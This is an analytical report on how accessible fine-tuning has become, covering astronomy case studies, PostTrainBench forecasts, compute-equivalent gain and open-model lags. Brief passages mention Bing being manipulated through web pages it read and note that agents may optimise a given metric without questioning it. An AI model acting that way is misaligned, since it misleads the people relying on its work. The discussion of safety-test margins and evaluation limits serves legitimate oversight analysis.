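About 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and the other 55% had fewer. Longpre and colleagues chose that threshold to leave out models that hardly anyone but the maker uses. These figures don't show how many models had no downloads. Hugging Face's 2026 report says the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, but this seems to misread the study, which gives that share for all 2,875 models in its smaller sample.

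### What an upload can't show

The "unaffiliated user" category does not show whether someone knows how to train models. It includes a Google engineer with a personal account, and it may leave out a physicist who has never trained a model but uploads through a university's account. Even if the site recorded job titles, they would not show whether a colleague, a chat assistant or an agent had done the work.

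Laufer and colleagues found that the descriptions of about 30% of derived models mention automatic generation. They suggest that this text comes from fine-tuning software, which can fill in the description. Experts use the same software, so the text shows that standard tools are popular but not who needs them. The study also reports that 23.69% of models use automated training, but this figure may only count models tagged as compatible with Hugging Face's automated training tool. If so, it doesn't show that many people train models without writing code.

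Downloads are also a poor guide to quality. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a small, old model that is downloaded automatically whenever developers test a popular piece of software. A model that writes excellent letters for one clinic might have no downloads from anyone else.

*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a more direct check of 80 randomly chosen adapters from two model families. Only six passed. The most common fault was that the adapter belonged to a different base model from the one in the test, as when someone trains it for version 0.2 and the tester loads version 0.1. Such an adapter may work well on the right model, so the audit is better evidence of the danger of picking an adapter from a list than of how well people train them.

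Another 18% or so of the adapters had weights close to zero. A LoRA adapter has no effect on the model before training, so these may come from runs that barely trained anything. A novice could easily upload one without noticing, because the model would still give the same sensible answers as before.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of Hugging Face discussions, concludes that many people want to fine-tune models but find it technically hard. In about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning, users ask for help with the process itself. That proportion can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people who succeed have less reason to post, and people with a good AI assistant may ask it instead of the forum.

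### Two models made by astronomers

Astronomers have built two small models that turn plain-English requests into something a computer can run. *STILTS-NLI* (Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes commands for STILTS, a set of tools for handling large tables of astronomical data. *A Natural Language Interface for Efficient Data Retrieval in SDSS* (Tamhane, 2025) describes one that writes database queries for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which has catalogued stars and galaxies across much of the sky.

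| | STILTS commands | Sky-survey queries |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | four people at Bristol's School of Physics | one astronomer in Alabama |
| Starting model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters |
| Data | 6,228 requests with commands | about 2,500 requests with queries |
| Training | SFT, after one pass through the manual | SFT with LoRA, rank 8 |
| Time | about 30 minutes on one A6000 card | about 40 minutes on one T4 card |
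| Main results | 4 of 4 new requests correct | about 94% of queries ran; 60–70% had the right meaning |

Neither paper gives the cost of its training run. At the $3 an hour that PostTrainBench's researchers allowed for a much faster GPU, either run would cost about $2 or less, and the data was the larger expense.

The STILTS manual contained only about 150 usable examples, so Shaw and colleagues asked language models to write more. They settled on NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and gave it the manual. It produced 7,270 pairs of requests and commands, covering 12 of the 49 STILTS tasks. The team then ran each command through a syntax checker inside STILTS that ordinary users can't reach directly. Excluding two plotting tasks that the checker couldn't handle properly, a third of the commands failed, some only because they referred to files that didn't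 exist.

Many of the faults followed a pattern, such as missing quotation marks, so the team could repair them in bulk. In all, they fixed 2,014 commands and discarded 1,042. They also knowingly kept some flawed examples. When a user gives a search radius of 20 arcminutes, the model may write "20/60" to convert it to degrees, but STILTS doesn't do the division, so the user has to correct the command by hand.

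Tamhane started from the survey's tutorials and wrote a small set of examples himself. He used ChatGPT to rephrase the requests and a script to generate more pairs of requests and queries by combining properties such as colour, brightness and distance within physically sensible ranges. He ran every query on the survey's own server, fixed those that failed, and checked the meaning of most of them by hand.

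### How good the astronomers' models are

Tamhane's test is the more informative of the two because he measured meaning separately from syntax. If the queries that failed to run also count as having the wrong meaning, between 24 and 34 of every 100 queries ran without an error but didn't match the request. For example, the model sometimes set both an upper and a lower limit when the request had only one. An astronomer who can't read the query would get a plausible list of the wrong galaxies. The test requests came from the same collection as the training data, and much of that collection was made from templates, so results might be worse on real users' requests.

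He left the learning rate at the software's default of 0.00005, a quarter of the rate Dettmers and colleagues used with QLoRA on somewhat larger models. He doesn't report trying any other value. A better setting might have raised the score, or the errors may come from the examples he didn't check. He also gives no result for the original Phi-2 or for a general model with a good prompt, so the paper doesn't show how much the training helped.

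In September and October 2025, Shaw and colleagues gave four requests to their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the free version of GPT-5. Their model got all four right, Gemini got three and GPT-5 got two. The general models failed on harder requests, where they invented functions that STILTS doesn't have. With only four requests, the gap between Shaw and colleagues' model and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

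The team also tested the model on 622 pairs held back from training. The model averaged 0.91 out of 1 for how closely its commands resembled the expected ones, a measure with the same weakness as ROUGE. A 27-billion-parameter version took about 12 hours on four powerful processors and scored 0.89.

### The expertise behind these models

Experts built the STILTS model. Team member Taylor appears to be the developer of STILTS, which would explain how the team could use its internal checker. The project also had support from a doctoral training centre in AI and machine learning. The team trained the model in two stages and watched for overfitting, where a model starts to memorise its examples. They kept the version from step 1,400, after about two passes through the examples.

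Tamhane is closer to a non-expert. He works in a physics and astronomy department, used a standard library with mostly default settings, and had ChatGPT help debug his code. His paper doesn't describe his background in machine learning, so he may know more than a novice. But his project shows that one scientist who can program can train a small model in under an hour with a chat assistant's help.

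In both projects, the astronomers could automatically check whether thousands of AI-written commands and queries ran, but a person still had to check their meaning. The clinic has no such automatic test, so its physicians would have to do both kinds of checking by reading.

Some practical projects are much larger. *Technical Report* (2025), from a team at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, describes in nearly 40 pages how the team adapted a model to Q, a programming language. Its full title includes the phrase "full-stack fine-tuning". The report's length may only reflect its thoroughness, but a physician who completed a 40-minute run like Tamhane's shouldn't expect every job to be that simple.

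### Failures rarely leave a record

All three teams had something worth publishing. A clinic whose model wrote worse letters than before would probably delete it and go back to dictation, and nobody else would hear of it. Suppose 100 clinics try and 20 succeed. If half of the successes and one in 40 of the failures lead to a paper or blog post, readers see ten successes and two failures, which is an apparent success rate of 83% instead of the real 20%.

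The gap may be smaller for uploads, since some people publish whatever they make, including adapters that do nothing. But few people upload a run that crashed. Logs that include every attempt, such as those of Ma and colleagues' TREX system, are less encouraging. Published cases can therefore show that something is possible and roughly what it requires, but not how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

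### Agents that do the job on request

The same bias affects stories about agents, and some also have a commercial motive. In December 2025, Hugging Face, which makes money from people who train and host models, published an account of Claude fine-tuning an open model. Its staff also know which models, data and settings work well together. The account is reasonable evidence that an agent can handle the technical steps when someone knowledgeable sets up the job, and PostTrainBench shows this under stricter conditions. But the account is weak evidence that a physician would get the same result by typing the same request.

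Shaw and colleagues had mixed results when they used AI for one step of fine-tuning, generating examples. They asked several models for varied examples and explained that these would be used to fine-tune a language model. Models from before August 2025 often invented expressions that STILTS doesn't accept. When asked for more than 20 examples at a time, newer models wrote a Python script that cycled through the possible arguments. This covered the commands well but produced requests that didn't sound like what a person would type.

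The script was sensibly programmed, but its output would have made poor training data. Shaw and colleagues noticed because they read the examples and knew how astronomers talk. They switched to NotebookLM, which wrote more natural requests, about 100 at a time. A user who checked only the number of examples would have trained on the script's output, and the model might then have struggled with ordinary English. This is one team's experience with models now about a year old, but Wang and colleagues saw newer agents neglect their data in a similar way.

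A useful first-hand account from a non-expert would include the exact request, the number of failed runs, every point where the person stepped in, and a comparison of the fine-tuned model with the original model and a good prompt.

### Hosted services and better prompts

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to its deprecation notice, but other companies still sell fine-tuning. *ALTO* (2026) lists managed LoRA training from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, and treats them as proof that training as a service works commercially. *ALTO* presents a system for running many LoRA jobs efficiently, so its developers have some interest in a growing market. Thinking Machines entered the same market with Tinker in 2025. A list of sellers isn't evidence of how many customers they have, and one company's exit doesn't mean demand is falling.

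Better prompting has probably removed some of the need for fine-tuning, as the Dutch hospital's draft replies suggest. The STILTS project gives a rough idea of how far a prompt could go in 2025. NotebookLM had access to the whole manual, and a third of its commands still failed the check. But many of the failures had the same few causes, and a line in the prompt about quotation marks might have prevented a good share of them. Shaw and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini doesn't settle whether prompting could replace fine-tuning, because the requests they list don't include the manual.

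People also fine-tune for reasons that a better prompt doesn't address. Shaw and colleagues wanted a tool that would run on an ordinary laptop, cost nothing per request and stay the same when a company updated its models. Tamhane wanted one that worked offline. On Hugging Face, questions about fine-tuning cluster around small models, making up 25.0% of the discussion tags for Phi-2, which Tamhane chose, and 27.3% for Florence-2-large, which has under a billion parameters. Small models are also cheaper to train, so this pattern doesn't prove that their users tried prompting a large model and found it inadequate.

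The finished STILTS tool uses both approaches. The fine-tuned Gemma model turned every input into a command, even a greeting, so Shaw and colleagues put an ordinary instruct model, Llama 3.2 3B, in front of it, with a prompt that describes when to pass a request on. Together, the two models need about 12 GB of memory, compared with 5 GB for the tuned model alone.

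## What the evidence implies for capability forecasts

Forecasters have to predict the frontier, meaning how capable the best AI systems will be at a given date, separately from access, meaning how many people will be able to reach a given level of capability and at what cost. When Tamhane finished training his model, one more astronomer could query a sky survey in plain English, but the best AI systems had not improved.

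Easier fine-tuning affects who can adapt a model more directly than it affects how capable the strongest models are. The companies that build those models already employ people who can choose a learning rate, so a tool that chooses one saves them only some time. For a clinic, the lack of such an engineer may be the only barrier. Easier fine-tuning can still affect the strongest models indirectly, because agents free experts for other work and because someone is more likely to find a better method when more people experiment.

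A rough access forecast multiplies three numbers:

people who succeed = people who want to fine-tune × share who can get the tools × share of those who succeed

If 10,000 clinics wanted their own model, 80% of them could get the tools, and 20% of those succeeded, then 1,600 would end up with a useful model. Doubling the success rate would add 1,600 more. The evidence on access to tools is good, since training costs little and agents can run it. The success rate is close to a guess, because nobody has run a trial with novices. The number of clinics that want their own model may be falling, since better prompting gives people less reason to fine-tune.

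### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasts of frontier capabilities often start from training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. A forecast based only on that number will miss later improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to express all of these as equivalent increases in training compute.

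Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is

CEG = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute that a developer would need to reach the improved model's performance without the improvement.

Toolformer was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its initial training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 21 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 21-fold increase in training compute.

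The fine-tuning took little compute. It ran for 2,000 steps of 128 examples, each 1,024 tokens long, or 262 million tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 6 billion parameters takes about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of what the initial training took. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, a 21-fold gain would equal a little over two years of that growth.

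An enhancement's equivalent in training compute applies only to the tests on which it was measured. Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute on question answering, but it gained nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool. More initial training usually improves a model at almost everything, while most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues examined help with a few kinds of task.

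Most of those enhancements had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the initial training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At that price, 1% is $500,000, and the 0.01% that was enough for some enhancements is $5,000. These figures leave out human labour, which can be the larger expense. One project that Davidson and colleagues cover needed people to judge 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. AI helpers mainly reduce labour, so they could make enhancements much cheaper without changing the compute cost.

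The measure is also least reliable where its values are highest. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900, based on people's preferences, by multiplying 30 for supervised fine-tuning by 130 for RLHF. No GPT-3 model in that comparison had 3,900 times the compute of the smallest one, so the estimate extends the trend far beyond the data. Davidson and colleagues also note that RLHF trained the model to win this kind of preference comparison, and they found no gain on many standard language tests.

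A large value can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 times more compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of checking answers raised it by 8. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better checking was equivalent to about 8 times more compute (200^(8/20)). If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to about 69 times more (200^(8/10)). Davidson and colleagues didn't run their own experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method looks best.

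The greater risk for forecasters is counting the same improvement twice. A trend line fitted to the scores of released models already includes the effects of RLHF, tools and better data, because developers applied them before the models were tested. Adding a compute-equivalent gain for these enhancements makes sense only if the trend describes base models, or if the forecaster expects enhancements to arrive faster than before.

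### Why safety tests need a margin

Enhancements also complicate safety testing, since a test measures what a model can do with the tools and prompts the testers had at the time. METR's example protocol therefore adds a safety margin for later improvements. These could come from the developer before the next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

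Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds on 50% of certain tasks, and testers measure 40%. The model passes on that score alone, but it fails if the developer adds a margin of 15 points, because someone could plausibly raise its score to 55% before the next test.

METR's 2024 experiments are among the few sources of evidence on how large the margin should be. METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent raised its success rate by 8 percentage points, but the rates before and after each had a margin of error of 6 points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the true improvement could be anywhere from about zero to 16 or 17 points. That range probably overstates the uncertainty, because both agents attempted the same tasks, but a margin of exactly 8 points would still be too small.

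METR also had less access to the model than someone who had stolen it would. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably trained only a small part of the model. It didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR found some evidence that a competently post-trained model is hard to improve dramatically, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

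Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of building in a safety margin. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks. They also suggest that a developer who monitors how customers use a model, and can cut off risky uses, may need a smaller margin.

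A developer can't do that after releasing the weights for download. The margin then has to cover whatever anyone can add for as long as people use the model, and capable AI helpers let more people add something. Later tuning can also weaken the model's safety training. A margin based on what a few experts managed in a few weeks may therefore be too small for an open model, even if it was reasonable for a hosted one.

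### Two ways to extend the PostTrainBench scores

The PostTrainBench scores are the obvious series to extrapolate, because they measure how well agents fine-tune models without human help. Grouped by release date, the best general-purpose agents scored 9.9% in September 2025, 19.7% in November, 23.2% in February 2026 and 36.2% in July, an average rise of 2.63 points a month. If m is the number of months after July 2026, a straight line gives

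score = 36.2 + 2.63m

This line reaches 51.1%, the average of the official instruct models, after 5.7 months, or around the end of 2026.

The other simple assumption is that progress slows as agents approach the official models. The gap to those models shrank from 41.2 points to 14.9 in ten months, or by about 9.7% a month. If it keeps shrinking at that rate,

score = 51.1 − 14.9 × 0.903^m

This curve gets ever closer to 51.1% but never reaches it.

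| Date | Straight line | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 44.1% | 40.1% |
| January 2027 | 52.0% | 43.0% |
| July 2027 | 67.8% | 46.7% |
| July 2028 | 99.3% | 49.8% |

The straight line comes within five points of the official models in November 2026, about seven months before the curve does. The line comes within one point in December 2026, but the curve doesn't until the autumn of 2028. The gap between the two forecasts grows from about seven months to almost two years, even though both use the same first and last scores.

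The two scores in between don't show whether the line or the curve is the better forecast. The curve is closer to the November 2025 score of 19.7%, giving 17.5% compared with the line's 15.2%. For February 2026, the line gives 23.1%, almost exactly the actual score of 23.2%, while the curve gives 26.3%. Scores for these two agents varied by about two points from run to run, so chance may explain part of the errors. One new score for October 2026 might not show which forecast is better either, but the two will be nine points apart by January 2027.

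Progress may slow somewhat. About 59% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining gap is in competition mathematics and creative writing, the two tasks on which it had closed the least of the gap. Function calling, which produced much of the early progress, has almost no room left for improvement. According to *PostTrainBench*, approaching the official models' performance probably requires reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods, but agents have mostly used simple SFT.

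Different agents have different weaknesses. *TrainExplorer* lists creative writing scores of 36.1% for Opus 4.8 and 26.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that matched the highest-scoring general-purpose agent on each benchmark would score 39.7% overall. That figure is slightly inflated, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky runs, but it suggests that the next few points of improvement may not require any new ability.

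The official models aren't a natural ceiling either, since agents already beat them on function calling. With a ceiling of 70%, the same kind of curve would pass the official models in about May 2027. The four scores don't determine the ceiling, so the forecast date depends largely on which ceiling is chosen.

The researchers also plan to replace benchmarks that become too easy and to add newer base models. A forecast should therefore name the version of PostTrainBench, because scoring 50% on a harder version would be a different achievement.

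### Why a high score is not automated research

An agent that scored 51.1% on PostTrainBench would still not have automated AI research. The benchmark uses models with up to 4 billion parameters, and a failed job wastes at most about $30 of computing time, so an agent can learn by trial and error. Frontier training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so researchers have to judge from small experiments whether a method will work at a size nobody has tried. PostTrainBench doesn't test that judgement.

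The benchmark also gives every agent a metric. Choosing what to measure is often the hard part of research, as it is for a clinic that wants a model to write letters its doctors would sign. An agent could become excellent at improving the scores it is given without getting better at recognizing when a score is the wrong one to improve.

Finally, each run trains a model for only one benchmark. Epoch AI says the overall score reflects broad post-training competence, because it averages over four models and seven benchmarks. That is a fair description of the agent, but not of the models it trains, since none has to be good at more than one benchmark. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours and has to produce a single general-purpose model. When Wang and colleagues asked agents to improve a model in five domains at once, the gains were tiny.

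These limits make PostTrainBench more relevant to whether non-experts can fine-tune models than to frontier development. A non-expert usually wants a small model that is good at one task, and the benchmark resembles that problem quite closely if someone has already written a suitable test for the task.

### Forecasts of AI that builds its successor

Some people in the field nevertheless expect AI to take over its own development soon. In issue 449 of his newsletter, *ImportAI*, Jack Clark calls the growth in PostTrainBench scores "startling", though his answer to whether language models can refine others on their own is "Somewhat". He cares about AI-driven research because it bears on whether AI systems might eventually build their own successors. In May 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Clark put the probability of AI building its own successor with no human involvement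 at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

Clark's two numbers imply that if no such system exists by the first date, the chance of one appearing by the end of 2028 is about 43%. In that case, 70% of the original probability remains, and 30 points of it fall before the end of 2028, which gives 30/70. A forecaster who finds 43% too high for such a short period should lower Clark's second number, raise the first, or do both.

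Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he also has a stake in how people view the company's progress. His forecast covers the whole job of building a successor, including the research ideas and the initial training. PostTrainBench scores support his view that one part of this job is becoming easier to automate, but they can't justify a figure of 30% or 60% for the whole job.

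Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give a reason for caution. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Kang and colleagues' agents were likewise better at running experiments than at devising methods.

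Two papers are a very small sample. An agent whose work deserved acceptance 77% of the time would still fail both times about 5% of the time. The study is better evidence of where agents fall short than of how often they do. An agent can produce a complete set of working experiments that an expert in the subject doesn't consider good research, and a benchmark with a fixed metric wouldn't reveal this.

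A more general measure doesn't currently settle the question. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. In June 2026, it judged that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust because its tests contain too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. This makes the estimates very uncertain, but it doesn't indicate that progress has slowed. Forecasters therefore lack a reliable recent value for a trend line they often use.

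The fast view also depends on a feedback loop in which better agents build better models, which then make better agents. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work agents can do. If engineering takes 40% of the time in a research project and agents make it instantaneous, the project takes 60% as long, which makes it about 1.7 times faster. Improving the agents' engineering further would not shorten the project, because the remaining time goes on choosing questions, waiting for computers and interpreting results. *PostTrainBench* cites interviews in which AI researchers disagreed substantially about when automation would arrive and named computing power as a main constraint. If the loop had to wait for more chips, it would run much more slowly than if it needed only better code.

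### Whether others would have developed RLHF

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that today's AI assistants would probably have arrived without RLHF. If so, forecasters have less reason to expect the next training method to bring a jump in capability than if RLHF had made those assistants possible. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he was answering critics who said that the work had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable.

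At the time, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits, because training on good examples worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He also expected RLHF to become more valuable as models improved, which would make it more certain that someone else would develop it. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

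One critic replied that ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. The critic argued that competitors would have built their own RLHF systems if the method had been an obvious next step, but the only other company focused on capabilities to do so in the meantime was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited RLHF with most of that.

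Christiano disputed the comparison. The model behind ChatGPT was considerably better than the original GPT-3, and anyone could use it for free in a convenient chat window. OpenAI had also released two closely related models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations.

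Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in early 2023, and some people in the discussion believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company had a product it could sell. Others objected that the supervised training might have been poor, and that users could manipulate the chatbot through the web pages it read. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence for either side. It fits another participant's suggestion that RLHF improves good answers modestly but does more to prevent bad ones.

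The two sides ended up closer than they had first appeared. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses about the effect of the whole release, including the publicity and investment that followed.

Later evidence mostly favours Christiano on technical skill. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, SFT alone taught a model most of what it needed to diagnose failed training runs, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without human comparisons. The critic has a better case on ease of use. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version by a clear margin, and non-experts need a helper that understands badly phrased requests. Without RLHF, agents would probably have become able to fine-tune models at about the same time, but chat assistants that suited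 novices might have come somewhat later.

RLHF's history is a poor reason to expect sudden jumps in capability from new training methods, because several advances arrived together and each had a partial substitute. A forecaster can extend the measured trend, which already reflects all of these advances, and allow for the possibility that any one method matters less than its publicity suggests.

### When a strong helper becomes free to download

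Access also depends on whether people can download a model that is good at fine-tuning or must pay its developer to use it. In February 2026, the best open model on PostTrainBench was GLM 5, which scored 13.9%. The best closed models had passed that score between September and November 2025, about three to five months earlier.

The lag then seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI lists GLM-5.2 as released on 16 June 2026 with unrestricted open weights, and it scored 31.7% in Claude Code. If the closed models improved steadily between their February and July scores, they reached that level around the beginning of June, which would put the open model only a few weeks behind. But a difference of three points between two runs can easily be chance, and at the recent rate of progress that would shift the estimated lag by more than a month. GLM 5 also ran in a different scaffold, which may account for part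 of GLM-5.2's improvement over it.

The result for Kimi K3, another open model, is similar. It scored 32.0%, which is 4.3 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, or less than two months of progress. Most of its weakness is in function calling, where it scored 9.7%. If it had matched GPT-5.6 Sol there, its overall score would have been 38.3%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. MiniMax reports 37.1% on *PostTrainBench* for its open model M3, but a company's own figure deserves less weight until someone else repeats the test.

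A reasonable estimate for the lag is two to four months. An open helper with GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at this job would then arrive between September and November 2026. An open model with a better procedure may already match it, since GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% inside TrainExplorer. The lag could be longer for other skills, such as interpreting a novice's vague request, which PostTrainBench doesn't measure.

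Leads at the top are also short. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. So someone who can't use the best model because of its price or its maker's rules usually doesn't have to wait long for a rival of similar ability.

Downloading a free model to act as the helper saves a non-expert less money than one might expect. In PostTrainBench, GLM 5 cost about $170 in API fees for all 28 jobs, or roughly $6 each, while renting the graphics card cost up to $30 per job. Running a large open model on one's own hardware could easily cost more than paying for API access, since the largest ones need several data-centre cards.

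Control over the models matters more. A hospital that runs both the helper and the target model on its own machines can let the helper read patients' letters without sending them to another company. It can also keep the same helper for years, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model or, as OpenAI is doing, close a fine-tuning service. But it also means that no provider can watch for misuse or stop it. Once an open helper is good enough for a task, forecasters should assume that the capability will stay available, whatever frontier companies later restrict.
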